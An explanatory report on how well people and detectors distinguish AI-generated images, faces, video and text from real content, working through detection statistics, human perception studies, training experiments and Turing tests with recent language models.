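# How Long People and Machines Will Be Able to Tell Synthetic Content from Real Content

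## What it means to tell synthetic content from real content

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that a generative model has produced or substantially altered. A generative model is a program that learns the patterns in a large body of human writing or recordings and produces new items of the same kind, such as an essay, a portrait, a cloned voice or a few seconds of film. Real content comes from a person writing, or from a camera or microphone recording something that happened.

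People have ordinary reasons to want to know whether content is synthetic or real. A teacher wants the student's own essay, a shopper wants reviews by actual customers, and a newsroom wants to know whether a video shows an event that took place. Some files include identifying information, such as a hidden watermark from the generator or a signed record of where the file came from, but many do not. Discrimination means sorting synthetic from real by examining the content alone. People do this by looking, reading and listening. Detectors are programs that do it by computing a score for how likely an item is to be synthetic.

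Generators keep improving, so people and machines may both eventually lose the ability to tell synthetic content from real content. Predicting when this will happen requires first defining that ability, and the usual measure, the percentage of correct answers, is a poor guide to whether someone or something has it.

### One item, two possible answers

In the basic task, an observer judges whether a single item is real or synthetic. *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses a typical case. Each of 1,667 adults judged 20 face portraits, one at a time. Ten were photographs and ten came from two image generators. The adults were right 85% of the time.

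Other experimenters show two items side by side, one real and one synthetic, and ask which is which. Random guessing scores 50% on both this task and the single-item task, but other scores aren't directly comparable because pairs are easier. The observer can compare the two items and knows that exactly one is synthetic. Under the standard statistical model of such judgements, someone who is right on 62% of single items, with no bias toward either answer, would be right on about 67% of pairs, and 84% on single items corresponds to about 92% on pairs. Images in a news feed don't come in such pairs, so single-item results are the better guide to daily life.

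Accuracy can be misleading when synthetic items are rare. If 100 of 10,000 images are synthetic, an observer who always answers "real" is 99% accurate but detects no synthetic images. Measuring performance separately on synthetic and real items avoids this problem. The true positive rate is the share of synthetic items that the observer flags as synthetic, and the false positive rate is the share of real items that the observer flags as synthetic. A detector that flags 90 of 100 synthetic images and 5 of 100 photographs has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on synthetic items (90%) and on real ones (95%), is 92.5%. The observer who always answers "real" is right on 0% of synthetic items and 100% of real ones, so their balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as chance.

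A detector outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it flags content as synthetic. Raising the threshold reduces false accusations but increases misses, so a detector has no single pair of error rates. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) suggests setting the threshold by policy. An evaluator would fix the highest tolerable false positive rate, say 0.5%, set each detector's threshold to meet it, and compare how much synthetic text each detector still catches.

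AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random synthetic item above a random real one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Suppose three synthetic texts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three human ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The synthetic text scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. In effect, AUROC is the detector's accuracy on the paired task. Like that task, it measures only ranking, and anyone who must act on a single item also needs a threshold.

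A detector can mislabel many real photographs as synthetic, depending on which images were used to set its threshold. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) ran twelve image detectors on a sample of up to 9,115 smartphone photographs. When they fitted the thresholds to images from an older family of generators, several detectors flagged no more than 11% of the photographs as synthetic. When they used the same rule to fit the thresholds to newer synthetic images, those detectors flagged between 17% and 91% of the photographs.

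People have no such dial to turn, but they do lean one way or the other. Psychologists describe this with two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well an observer separates the two kinds of item, and the criterion, c, measures which answer the observer favours:

d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(true positive rate) + z(false positive rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who flags 84% of synthetic faces and 16% of real ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. Someone who flags 98% of synthetic faces and 50% of real ones also has a d′ of about 2, but a c of about −1. The second person distinguishes the faces about as well as the first but is much more inclined to call any face synthetic. Their balanced accuracy is still lower, at 74% compared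 with 84%.

Kim and colleagues gave the same portraits to 19 AI models that can read images, and found that several were biased toward one answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flagged every synthetic face, but also 22.7% of the real photographs. Its d′ was 3.41 (after a small correction that keeps a perfect score from producing an infinite value), compared with 2.33 for adults in their twenties. Because of its bias toward "AI" (c = −0.97), its balanced accuracy was only 88.6%, about the same as the young adults' 88.5%. An unbiased observer with the same sensitivity would score about 96%. Claude Opus 4.8 was slightly more biased toward "AI" (c = −1.10), while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was strongly biased toward "real" (c = 1.45). The two had similar sensitivities, about 1.3 and 1.1 when calculated from the published rates. People in every age group had a c near 0.

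### What a flag is worth

All these measures start from items whose origin the experimenter knows. A teacher or a moderator starts from the flag and needs the reverse: given the flag, how likely is the item to be synthetic? That depends on the base rate, the share of synthetic items among everything under examination. Writing p for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate:

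share of flags that are right = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

Whole numbers make this easier to see. Each line below supposes 10,000 items.

| Observer | Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, 99% true positives, 1% false positives | 10% | 990 | 90 | 92% |
| Same detector | 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| Person, 62% accurate on both kinds | 10% | 620 | 3,420 | 15% |
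| Same person | 1% | 62 | 3,762 | 1.6% |

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how common synthetic content is, as well as on the detector's error rates. When real items outnumber synthetic ones 99 to 1, even an excellent detector that misjudges only 1% of each kind produces as many false flags as correct ones. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) considers a somewhat weaker detector, which catches 95% of AI-generated essays and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. It calculates that 16% of the flags would be correct if 1% of essays were AI-generated, and 95% if half were. A low base rate can also reverse the ranking of actual products. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single image detector with an ensemble. At a 1% base rate, 57% of the single detector's flags would be correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's, because the ensemble's false positive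 rate was 9.4 times as high.

The same arithmetic applies to the message "98% AI-generated" on a teacher's screen. As Schnell points out, the figure might be a rescaled score, a rank within some reference collection or an estimate of how many sentences look machine-made. It can be the probability that a model wrote the essay only if it includes an assumption about how many of the essays in that class are AI-generated.

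A false positive rate depends on both the detector and the population whose writing it checks. One clean way to measure it is to use text from before capable language models existed, so that every flag is an error. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a study of how much web text is machine-written, did this with pages from 2019 to 2021. But a rate measured on web pages may not hold for other writers. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven text detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers and found an average false positive rate of 61.3%. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the same essays, the rate fell to 11.6%, so AI help made the essays look more human to the detectors. Those detectors are old now, and a later team that trained detectors specifically for graduate admission test essays found no bias against non-native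 speakers.

Requiring two detectors to agree can offset some of the reliability lost when synthetic content is rare. Among 1.77 million of the old English-language pages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, two detectors both flagged 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected by chance, so their mistakes on human text were essentially unrelated. If two of the 99% detectors in the table erred independently, about 99% of their joint flags would be right at the 1% base rate, compared with 50% for one detector alone. The web-page result covers only one pair of detectors and one kind of text, however, and detectors with similar training may well make similar mistakes.

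### Mixed human and machine content

A lot of writing is neither wholly human nor wholly synthetic. Schnell gives three cases to show how much a single label leaves out about how a text was written. One writer drafts alone and asks a model to fix the grammar, another takes an outline from a model and writes every sentence, and a third rebuilds a machine draft paragraph by paragraph.

Measured error rates depend on where researchers draw the line between synthetic and real content. *MixDetect* (2026) scores the same texts in three ways: any AI involvement against none, fully generated text against everything else, and a three-way split into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested the detector GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero rarely labelled them "AI", but the false positive rate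 rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted its "mixed" label as a flag and lowered the required confidence.

AI-edited text differs in kind from AI-generated text, not just in degree. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) had models edit human documents and measured how much each document changed. Their edit ratio is the number of word changes between the two versions divided by the length of the longer one. Unedited human text gets 0, and fully generated text gets 1 by convention. A classifier that used 14 features of style, such as variety of vocabulary, separated generated from human text with an AUROC of 0.97 and generated from edited text with 0.98, but edited from human text with only 0.80. A detector built to spot editing separated edited from human text with 0.97, but edited from generated text with only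 0.85. How well software can detect AI text therefore depends on whether a model generated the text or edited it, and on what the text is being compared with.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) count content that mixes human and machine work as synthetic, with exceptions for standard editing and for changes that do not substantially alter the original. The transparency obligations have applied since 2 August 2026. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* gives spelling and grammar correction as examples of exempt editing. The law firm Covington reported that an earlier draft would also have exempted noise reduction and minor colour adjustment, but not removing an object or altering a face.

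This report counts text as synthetic if a model wrote or substantially rewrote it, and as real if a person wrote it, even if a model corrected the spelling and grammar. Text that a model edited more heavily, but in which the writer's draft is still recognisable, is classed as mixed. The report gives error rates for mixed text separately from those for telling synthetic text from real text.

The distinction is harder to draw for photographs. Keuper and Keuper (2025), in *Deepfakes*, point out that phones take over 90% of all photographs and compute each picture, often using neural networks closely related to image generators to merge several exposures and lenses. They argue that "real" needs a clear technical definition. Von Stryk and Keuper use a workable one, in which a camera's capture of a physical scene is real whatever processing the phone applied, and an image is fake only if a generative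 model synthesised its content.

That covers night mode and noise reduction, but it works less well when the phone's own software is the generative model. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) describes a licence plate too distant for the lens to resolve, which a generative zoom might "enhance" with invented detail. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has the best rule for such cases, which is to treat an item as synthetic only when a generative step has materially changed the property in question. This report uses that rule from here on. Under it, the picture is a real photograph if the question is whether a car stood in the street, but a synthetic one if the question is what the car's plate number was.

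### Four different failures

"Discrimination fails" can describe four events, and they could lie years apart.

Unaided people may eventually do no better than chance at telling synthetic content from real content. The evidence would be a d′ of zero, with a narrow margin of error, in a large sample of people judging typical output from current generators rather than fakes handpicked by an experimenter. Accuracy near 50% would not be enough, because a strong bias toward one answer can hide real sensitivity. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, scored only 58% on the portraits despite a d′ above 1. Different people would also reach chance at different times. In Kim and colleagues' data, d′ was 2.33 for people in their twenties and 0.87 for those in their sixties.

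A static detector, one that nobody updates after its first training, can fail much sooner. Researchers can test for this by running the detector on content from generators released later. Von Stryk and Keuper ran this kind of test on twelve detectors, most of which had near-perfect scores in the papers that introduced them. On a 2026 collection of real and generated images, the best AUROC was 0.624, and at a false positive rate of 5% no detector caught more than 13.5% of the synthetic images. Five detectors had AUROCs below 0.5 because they tended to rate real images as more likely to be synthetic than the generated ones, so reversing their scores would put them above chance.

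Such results provide little evidence about a maintained detector, which its developers retrain on the output of each new generator. Testing one means giving its developers ample samples from the new generator, letting them retrain, and measuring the true positive rate on fresh items at a fixed false positive rate. If performance recovers, only the static version had failed. If several teams retrain with plenty of data and still catch about 1% of synthetic items while wrongly flagging 1% of real ones, maintained detectors have also reached chance. They would have stopped being useful before then, at a point that depends on the use. Jia and colleagues note that a score may be good enough to pick items for closer review but far too weak for a public accusation.

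It may also become impossible for any detector to work, because the generator's output follows the same statistical distribution as real content (the total variation distance between the two distributions limits how well any detector can do). No experiment can observe this directly, because when every known detector fails, there may still be a difference that nobody has found. A single detector that reliably beats chance on fresh items is enough to show that the distributions still differ. The best indirect evidence that they match would be detection accuracy staying at chance for a long time while detectors grew larger, training samples multiplied and test items got longer.

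If no possible detector can tell synthetic content from real content, then maintained detectors, static detectors and people all fail too, since a person is also a detector in the statistical sense. Otherwise, they can fail in almost any order. A neglected detector can fail while ordinary people still see the difference, and people can fall to chance while machines can still tell the two apart. On the portraits in Kim and colleagues' study, the best models already do better than young adults.

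## How well people recognise generated images, faces and video

People recognise images from new generators much less often than images from old ones. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, US adults identified about 71% of images from early versions of Midjourney, a popular image generator, but only 54% of images from models released since 2025 (Das, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*).

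The 71% and 54% figures are both true positive rates, so how close 54% is to chance depends on how many real photographs people also flagged. Their d′ would be 0 if they flagged 54% of real photographs, and about 0.6 if they flagged 30%. The decline from 71% to 54% is easier to interpret, because it lowers d′ by about 0.45 whatever the false positive rate was, as long as it was the same in both cases.

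The survey firm Conjointly measured how accurately people identified photographs and AI-generated images in June 2023, October 2024 and September 2025. In the third survey, described in *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?*, 301 US adults judged six photographs and six images from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Two academic experiments with 2025 generators also give both rates. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to judge pictures of men and women, some made with Midjourney v7. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes the original experiment, with 1,664 participants, on the face portraits that Kim and colleagues later showed to AI models. The public data that Kim and colleagues reanalysed has 1,667 participants. The d′ values below are calculated from the two accuracy figures.

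| Study | Accuracy on synthetic images | Accuracy on photographs | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjointly, June 2023 | 56% | 57% | 0.33 |
| Conjointly, October 2024 | 48% | 51% | −0.03 |
| Conjointly, September 2025 | 52% | 49% | 0.03 |
| Pavão, Midjourney v7 | 51.8% | 55.8% | 0.19 |
| Kim and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 84.7% | 85.7% | 2.1 |

Conjointly's respondents did slightly better than chance in 2023 and no better than chance afterwards. This fits Epoch AI's trend, but six synthetic images are a very small sample of what a generator can produce. Replacing one image that 70% of people recognise with one that 30% recognise would change the average by almost 7 points, however many people took the survey. In 2025, 42% of respondents felt confident or extremely confident, although respondents as a whole did no better than chance.

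### Why accuracy ranges from 54% to 85%

Participants were right 54% of the time in Pavão's experiment and 85% of the time in Kim and Kim's, although both used 2025 generators and had online volunteers judge 20 images of people, one at a time. Much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the images.

Pavão took the captions of real photographs, ran each one through Midjourney several times and kept the most realistic results. Many of the rejected images still looked artificial. Kim and Kim showed each of 70 photographs to ChatGPT-4o and to Google's Imagen 3, asked each system to write a prompt that would recreate it, and gave the prompt back to the same system. This produced one portrait per photograph from each generator. Pavão's 54% therefore shows how well people do against a generator's best attempts, while Kim and Kim's 85% is closer to how well they do with typical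 output. Pavão points out that people who post generated pictures also tend to pick the most realistic ones, so a victim of fraud may well face images like Pavão's.

A much larger experiment confirms that selection matters. For *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) generated more than 3,000 images with Midjourney, Adobe's Firefly and Stable Diffusion. They kept 450 that did not look synthetic at first glance, added 149 photographs, and collected 749,828 judgements from 50,444 people. Human curation significantly affected accuracy, and the researchers concluded that the generators of 2024 could not produce large numbers of images indistinguishable from photographs without a person selecting the good ones.

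The task may also have made Kim and Kim's portraits easier to judge. Participants first judged four practice images and then learned the answers, which gave them a labelled example from each generator. All the photographs came from one collection of faces, whereas Pavão's came from a wide range of web images. Neither experiment varied these conditions, so it is unknown how many of the 31 points they explain. Kim and colleagues attribute the high score partly to the narrow, clean task. They also suggest that people may be learning the signs of synthetic images, though their data cannot test this. AI models judging the same images scored from 58% to 93%, so the portraits were not trivially easy.

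Accuracy also differs between generators from the same period. Kim and Kim's phone users were 88% accurate on Imagen 3 portraits and 80% accurate on ChatGPT-4o portraits, although the same people judged both sets and both generators had worked from the same photographs in July 2025. A study that tests only one or two generators can therefore overestimate or underestimate typical accuracy for its year by several percentage points.

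The subject of the picture seems to matter less. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, describes an online game called "Real or Not Quiz" that Microsoft researchers ran. More than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements and were right 62% of the time. They scored 65% on faces and 59% on landscapes, according to PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025). That six-point difference is far too small to explain the gap between Pavão's result and Kim and Kim's. Participants recognised 63% of the synthetic images, close to their overall accuracy, so they did not lean much toward either answer. The Microsoft researchers thought that 62% probably overestimated what people could do by the time their paper came out.

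Kamali and colleagues found that scene complexity also affects accuracy. They compared close-up portraits, full-body pictures, posed groups and candid groups. In a candid group, the generator has to get several bodies right, including how they touch each other and the objects around them.

Pavão found that quick answers were close to random and that accuracy rose with viewing time, but participants chose how long to look, so the slower ones may simply have been more careful people. Kamali and colleagues ruled out that explanation by randomly assigning viewing times of 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or no limit, and still found a significant effect. Most people scrolling through a feed give a picture much less attention than a participant who knows that some of the images are fake, so nearly all of these scores are probably higher than people would achieve in everyday life.

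### Who is looking

Accuracy averaged 85% overall but fell with age. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of the portrait data, people in their twenties were right 88.5% of the time, compared with 87.7% for those in their thirties, 80.5% in their forties, 71.8% in their fifties and 65.9% in their sixties. The sample was young because Kim and Kim recruited through online communities and social media. Giving the five age groups equal weight lowers the average to 79%.

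Accuracy fell by 0.61 points per year of age among phone users and by 0.23 among computer users, or 24 and 9 points over forty years. Small screens are a plausible reason, but participants chose their own devices and few older people used a computer. Among phone users in their sixties, women scored 16 points lower than men. Kim and Kim found no such gap among computer users, though few of them were older people.

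The age gap was wider on the harder images. Among phone users, accuracy fell by 0.76 points per year of age on ChatGPT-4o portraits and by 0.48 on Imagen 3 portraits. If that pattern holds for newer generators, the date when adults' average accuracy falls to chance will be too late for older adults and too early for younger ones.

### The cues that have disappeared and those that remain

The best-known signs of a synthetic image used to be anatomical mistakes. Nautilus' *What Goes on in Our Brains When We See an AI Face* (2026) describes mangled ears and an inhuman number of teeth as things of the past. An AI expert quoted in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* said that distorted fingers and unnatural eyes had largely disappeared.

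Anatomy is one of five kinds of flaw in the classification that Kamali and colleagues built from 2024 images, existing guides and participants' comments. The others are:

- style, such as shiny or plastic-looking textures
- function, such as an object that could not work as designed
- physics, such as a shadow that does not match the object casting it
- culture, such as people shown in a way that would be unlikely in their society.

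Researchers point out distorted hands and faces, implausible grips and mismatched shadows in a group of fake images that includes the pictures of Pope Francis in a designer puffer jacket and of Donald Trump's arrest, which went viral in March 2023. Such flaws help only people who look for them, and many people shared the Pope and Trump pictures anyway.

By late 2025, people judging portraits relied mostly on surface appearance. In Kim and Kim's study, about two thirds of phone users said they had looked for a painting-like appearance, and a similar share had looked at texture. After adjustment for age, sex and other cues, those who looked at texture scored 4.0 points higher, and those who looked for a painting-like appearance scored 2.4 points higher. The only other common cue reliably linked to accuracy was a general feeling about the picture (1.9 points).

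Even the useful cues explained very little of the variation in phone users' accuracy. Age and sex accounted for 26%, answers to questions about confidence, exposure to AI and attitude toward it accounted for another 9%, and the cues added less than 1%. Two people who both say they looked at texture may have looked at different things, and one may be better at seeing it. Resizing and compression can also remove fine detail from both synthetic images and photographs, which makes texture a less reliable cue.

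Another problem with relying on flaws is that one obvious flaw is enough to reject a picture, but no single detail proves that a picture is real. Response times reflect this difference. Phone users who correctly identified a synthetic portrait answered about half a second faster than those who correctly accepted a photograph. As flaws become rarer, more synthetic images will have none that a viewer can find, just like photographs.

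### Faces that look more real than photographs

Some synthetic faces look more real to people than photographs do, an effect psychologists call hyperrealism. Kim and Kim cite earlier work in which people judged some AI faces, especially white ones, to be human more often than they did actual human faces.

The University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026) describes an experiment that found the same effect and looked for its basis in the brain. Researchers scanned the brains of 126 people aged 18 to 89 while they rated how real 80 faces looked, half of them photographs and half synthetic. Younger and older adults both rated the synthetic faces as more real than the photographs, and the effect was stronger in older adults.

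The anterior insula, a brain region that helps pick out important or suspicious information, was less active when participants viewed the synthetic faces. The weaker its response, the more real people thought those faces were. This is a correlation, so the weaker response could be a cause or a consequence of that impression. Activity in the region did not differ significantly between younger and older adults, so it does not explain the age difference.

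Natalie Ebner, who led the study, thinks averaging is the likely explanation. A generator trained on many faces tends to produce faces near their average, with fewer distinctive features. People find such faces attractive and easy to process, and may take that ease as a sign that the faces are real.

These results seem to conflict with the portrait experiment, in which people were right 85% of the time and showed no bias toward answering "real" or "AI". The difference may come from how the researchers made the faces. Kim and Kim's generators had to recreate particular people, which leaves less room for drifting toward an average face. Their participants also practised with feedback and judged each face real or AI, whereas the Florida participants rated how real each face looked.

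Hyperrealism makes people worse than chance at telling real faces from synthetic ones, but it also means that they perceive a difference, because otherwise their average ratings of real and synthetic faces would be the same. They respond to something in the synthetic faces and draw the wrong conclusion from it. People might be able to learn to reverse their judgement, like the detectors whose scores work better in reverse.

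### Training people to spot synthetic faces

Researchers at the Australian National University tried to train people to tell real faces from synthetic ones, in a study published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in June 2026 (described in Yildirim, 2026, *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*). First, 45 participants judged whether faces were real or synthetic. They then completed six training blocks of 96 tasks each. In each task, they learned whether a face was real or synthetic and rated it on a broad quality such as symmetry or attractiveness.

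The training covered six qualities. On average, participants rated the synthetic faces as more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive, and the human faces as more expressive, distinctive and memorable. The researchers wanted participants to learn these differences through repeated examples, and did not tell them to use a checklist.

When participants went back to the original task, their average accuracy had "nearly doubled", and the best of them were almost perfect. To nearly double, their accuracy must have started at around 50% or below, which is roughly chance or worse, as hyperrealism would predict. Their impressions of the faces already contained the information they needed, and the training taught them how to interpret it.

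How useful this is now depends on whether the skill transfers to other generators. The faces came from StyleGAN3, which Nvidia released in 2021 and which is an older type of generator than most people use today. The researchers attribute the six differences to the way such a generator draws on the average of tens of thousands of training faces. Current systems can produce a crooked nose, a scar or an awkward expression on request, and can recreate a specific person from a photograph. Someone trained to distrust average faces might be no better at spotting these images, and might start to mistake real photographs of attractive, symmetrical people for generated ones.

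The portrait results also make it doubtful that training would transfer easily, because texture and a painted look, rather than overall proportions, helped people recognise ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 faces. Kim and Kim warn that cues from the older family of generators may not carry over to newer ones. A direct test would be to train people on StyleGAN3 faces and then measure their d′ on unselected faces from several current generators.

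Until someone runs that test, the study is good evidence that training can uncover an ability people did not know they had, but weak evidence that it would help them recognise the generated images they see today. The training would presumably also need new examples whenever generators changed, just as a detector does. Less demanding approaches seem to work less well. Kim and Kim interpret earlier research as showing that a list of cues may do little, while practice with feedback sometimes helps. Repeating the test did little for Pavão's participants, whose accuracy was 53.3% in their first session and 53.8% over all sessions.

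### Video

Evidence on video is older and mostly concerns deepfakes in which software alters a face in real footage. Studies disagree on how well people detect even these. Kim and Kim cite a 2021 experiment by Köbis and colleagues in which people could not reliably detect deepfakes, and neither awareness nor a financial incentive helped. Kamali and colleagues cite other work in which people did much better than guessing, perhaps because humans are good at processing how faces move. In a 2022 experiment by Groh and colleagues, participants recognised real videos more accurately than deepfakes and tended to answer "real".

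None of these experiments covers the models that now generate a whole clip from a written prompt. There seem to be no large published tests of people's accuracy on unselected clips from 2026 models, so there is no figure for video comparable with Epoch AI's 54% for images.

A video gives viewers more evidence than a still image because it has many frames and shows movement, and an object may change shape or vanish between frames. Someone who can pause and replay a video should therefore be able to judge whether it is synthetic at least as well as someone who sees only one of its frames. But most people watch a video once, often on a phone, and a short or blurry one may show little movement worth checking. It is therefore risky to assume that people will still recognise synthetic video years after they can no longer recognise synthetic images.

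### Can a vote make up for weak judges?

If individuals are only slightly better than chance, an obvious remedy is to ask many of them and take the majority answer. When judges make independent mistakes and each is right with probability p, the number needed for the majority to be right 95% of the time is approximately:

n ≈ 1.645² × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

At 54% accuracy this comes to about 420 judges. At the Microsoft quiz's 62% it would take about 45, and at 85% only five. Voting therefore takes the most judges when people are worst at the task and most need help. A platform could still find 420 people to look at an important picture.

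The larger problem is that people tend to be fooled by the same pictures. In Pavão's experiment, accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%. Some of this spread is luck, because each image received only about 39 judgements. But luck alone would typically have produced a range of about 34% to 74%, so some images were more deceptive than others.

Three independent voters are enough to get a reliable majority on an image that 87% of people judge correctly. But if only 26% of people judge an image correctly, the majority in a group of 420 voters would almost certainly be wrong, and adding voters would make a wrong majority even more likely.

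For example, suppose that 70% of people judge each image in one half of a set correctly, and 38% judge each image in the other half correctly. The average individual is then right 54% of the time, as in Pavão's experiment. A very large crowd would be right on every image in the first half and wrong on every image in the second, so it would score 50%, which is worse than the average individual.

For the majority vote of a large crowd with 54% average accuracy to be right on 95% of images, the images would have to be almost equally difficult. If the share of people who judged each image correctly followed a bell curve, its standard deviation could be no more than about 2.4 percentage points. Pavão's images varied far more than that. Adding more voters who make the same mistakes would not solve the problem, although adding a few who make different mistakes might help.

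## How well people recognise generated text and cloned voices

By early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, most people could do little better than guess whether a short text was written by a person or generated. Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023) describes an experiment with profiles for the dating site OkCupid, the rental site Airbnb and the freelancing site Guru.com. Participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, with similar accuracy on all three sites. People's accuracy on images fell as generators improved, but their accuracy on short texts was already close to chance.

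The participants tended to answer "human" when a profile had correct grammar, used the first person, mentioned family or sounded informal, but none of these was a reliable sign. Because they shared these wrong assumptions, a majority vote would not have helped much. Jeff Hancock, who led the work, worried that developers could optimise a model's language to fit the assumptions, making its text seem more human than text written by people.

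Most later reading experiments gave similar results. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices from 2025 and 2026. Consumers correctly classified 53% of restaurant reviews, trainee teachers 50% of school essays, and experienced surgeons 54% of full-length manuscripts in their own specialty. Some readers did better. In one study, 576 Hungarians correctly judged whether a human or an AI had written 66% of narrative texts in their language. In a study of German academic writing, 63 lecturers recognised 57% of the generated excerpts and 64% of the human ones, a d′ of about 0.5.

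These readers all knew they were looking for generated text, but people who are not looking for it may miss nearly all of it. Indicator's *Prevalence, effects, formats, and labeling of AI-generated deceptive content* summarises a 2024 experiment in which researchers secretly submitted 63 exam answers written by GPT-4 in five psychology courses. The markers flagged four as suspicious and mentioned AI as a possible explanation for only two of them.

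### Holding a conversation

Someone who talks to a model can choose the questions and follow up on an odd answer, which a reader cannot do. The standard experiment is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the two-party version, a judge chats by text with one partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine. In the three-party version, the judge chats with one of each and decides which is the person.

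Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego have run both two-party and three-party tests. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) and *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) report the two-party tests. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* and Dolan's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (2026) describe Jones and Bergen's later three-party tests. Segersven and Henttonen ran a three-party test in Finnish for *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026). The d′ values below are calculated from the published rates, and the Finnish row excludes three undecided judges.

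| Test | Model | Model taken for human | Real person taken for human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party, 2023 | GPT-4, best prompt | 49.7% | 66% | 0.42 |
| Two-party, 2024 | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% | 0.34 |
| Three-party, 5 minutes | GPT-4o | 21% | 79% | 1.14 |
| Three-party, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | 64% | 0.51 |
| Three-party, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | 27% | −0.87 |
| Three-party, 15 minutes | GPT-5, persona | 59% | 41% | −0.32 |
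| Three-party, Finnish, May 2026 | ChatGPT 5.2 | 48% | 52% | 0.05 |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which people took GPT-4o for human 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. Like Epoch AI's 54% for images, this figure is hard to interpret without a matching rate, in this case how often participants took real people for human. That rate was 67% in the 2024 test but could have been much higher in this one. In the three-party test, judges picked the same model over a real person only 21% of the time. Both results could be right, because the three-party judges could compare GPT-4o directly with a person, and the model seems to have been given no persona in that test.

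GPT-4.5 did much better when Jones and Bergen told it to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. Judges then chose it over the real person 73% of the time, making their accuracy 27%. As with hyperreal faces, people noticed a difference but misread it. Judges tended to answer "human" when a partner made small typos, didn't know something or replied informally, according to Dolan, and a model can do all of these on request.

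Without the persona, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human only 36% of the time. Bergen concluded that the models could appear human but were less able to work out how. The Finnish experiment suggests that newer models can work this out too. Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write its own instructions. They added only a rule to match the length of the human's answers. They had predicted that Finnish judges would spot the model, because Finnish is rare in training data and everyday Finnish differs a lot from written Finnish. But 17 judges were right and 16 were wrong. With so few judges, their true accuracy could be between about 35% and 68%, so they may have had a modest ability to spot the model, but they could not do it easily.

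The Finnish judges also explained each decision. When they relied on language, especially colloquial Finnish, wrong answers exceeded right ones by 35 percentage points. When they relied on signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, right answers exceeded wrong ones by 14 points. When they looked for known limitations of language models, right answers were ahead by 29 points, though on only 24 decisions. Most judges used the language cue at least once, and half of them started with it.

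A judge's knowledge can also matter. In an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, a model handled the facts and slang of climbing but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In the 2023 test, people who knew more about language models or had played more games were better at detecting GPT-4. A warning may also help. Ramos reports an experiment in which 21 women talked with either an AI or a human experimenter. Those who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not.

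*Who are you?* (2026), which is about models that imitate specific people, cites a game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. They were right in 68% of all games, but in only 60% of games with a bot.

### Expert readers

Some people are extremely good at recognising generated text. The best evidence is Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*. They took 150 articles from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and had language models write another 150 with the same titles, subtitles and approximate lengths. Readers saw the articles in five batches of 60, half human-written and half generated, and never learned which ones they had got wrong.

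Nine people judged the first batch, a mix of articles by GPT-4o and by humans. Four of them never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing. They labelled 57% of the synthetic articles and about 52% of the human ones as synthetic, a d′ of about 0.1, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The other five often used language models for writing work such as editing and copywriting. They labelled 93% of the synthetic articles and about 3% of the human ones as synthetic, a d′ of about 3.3.

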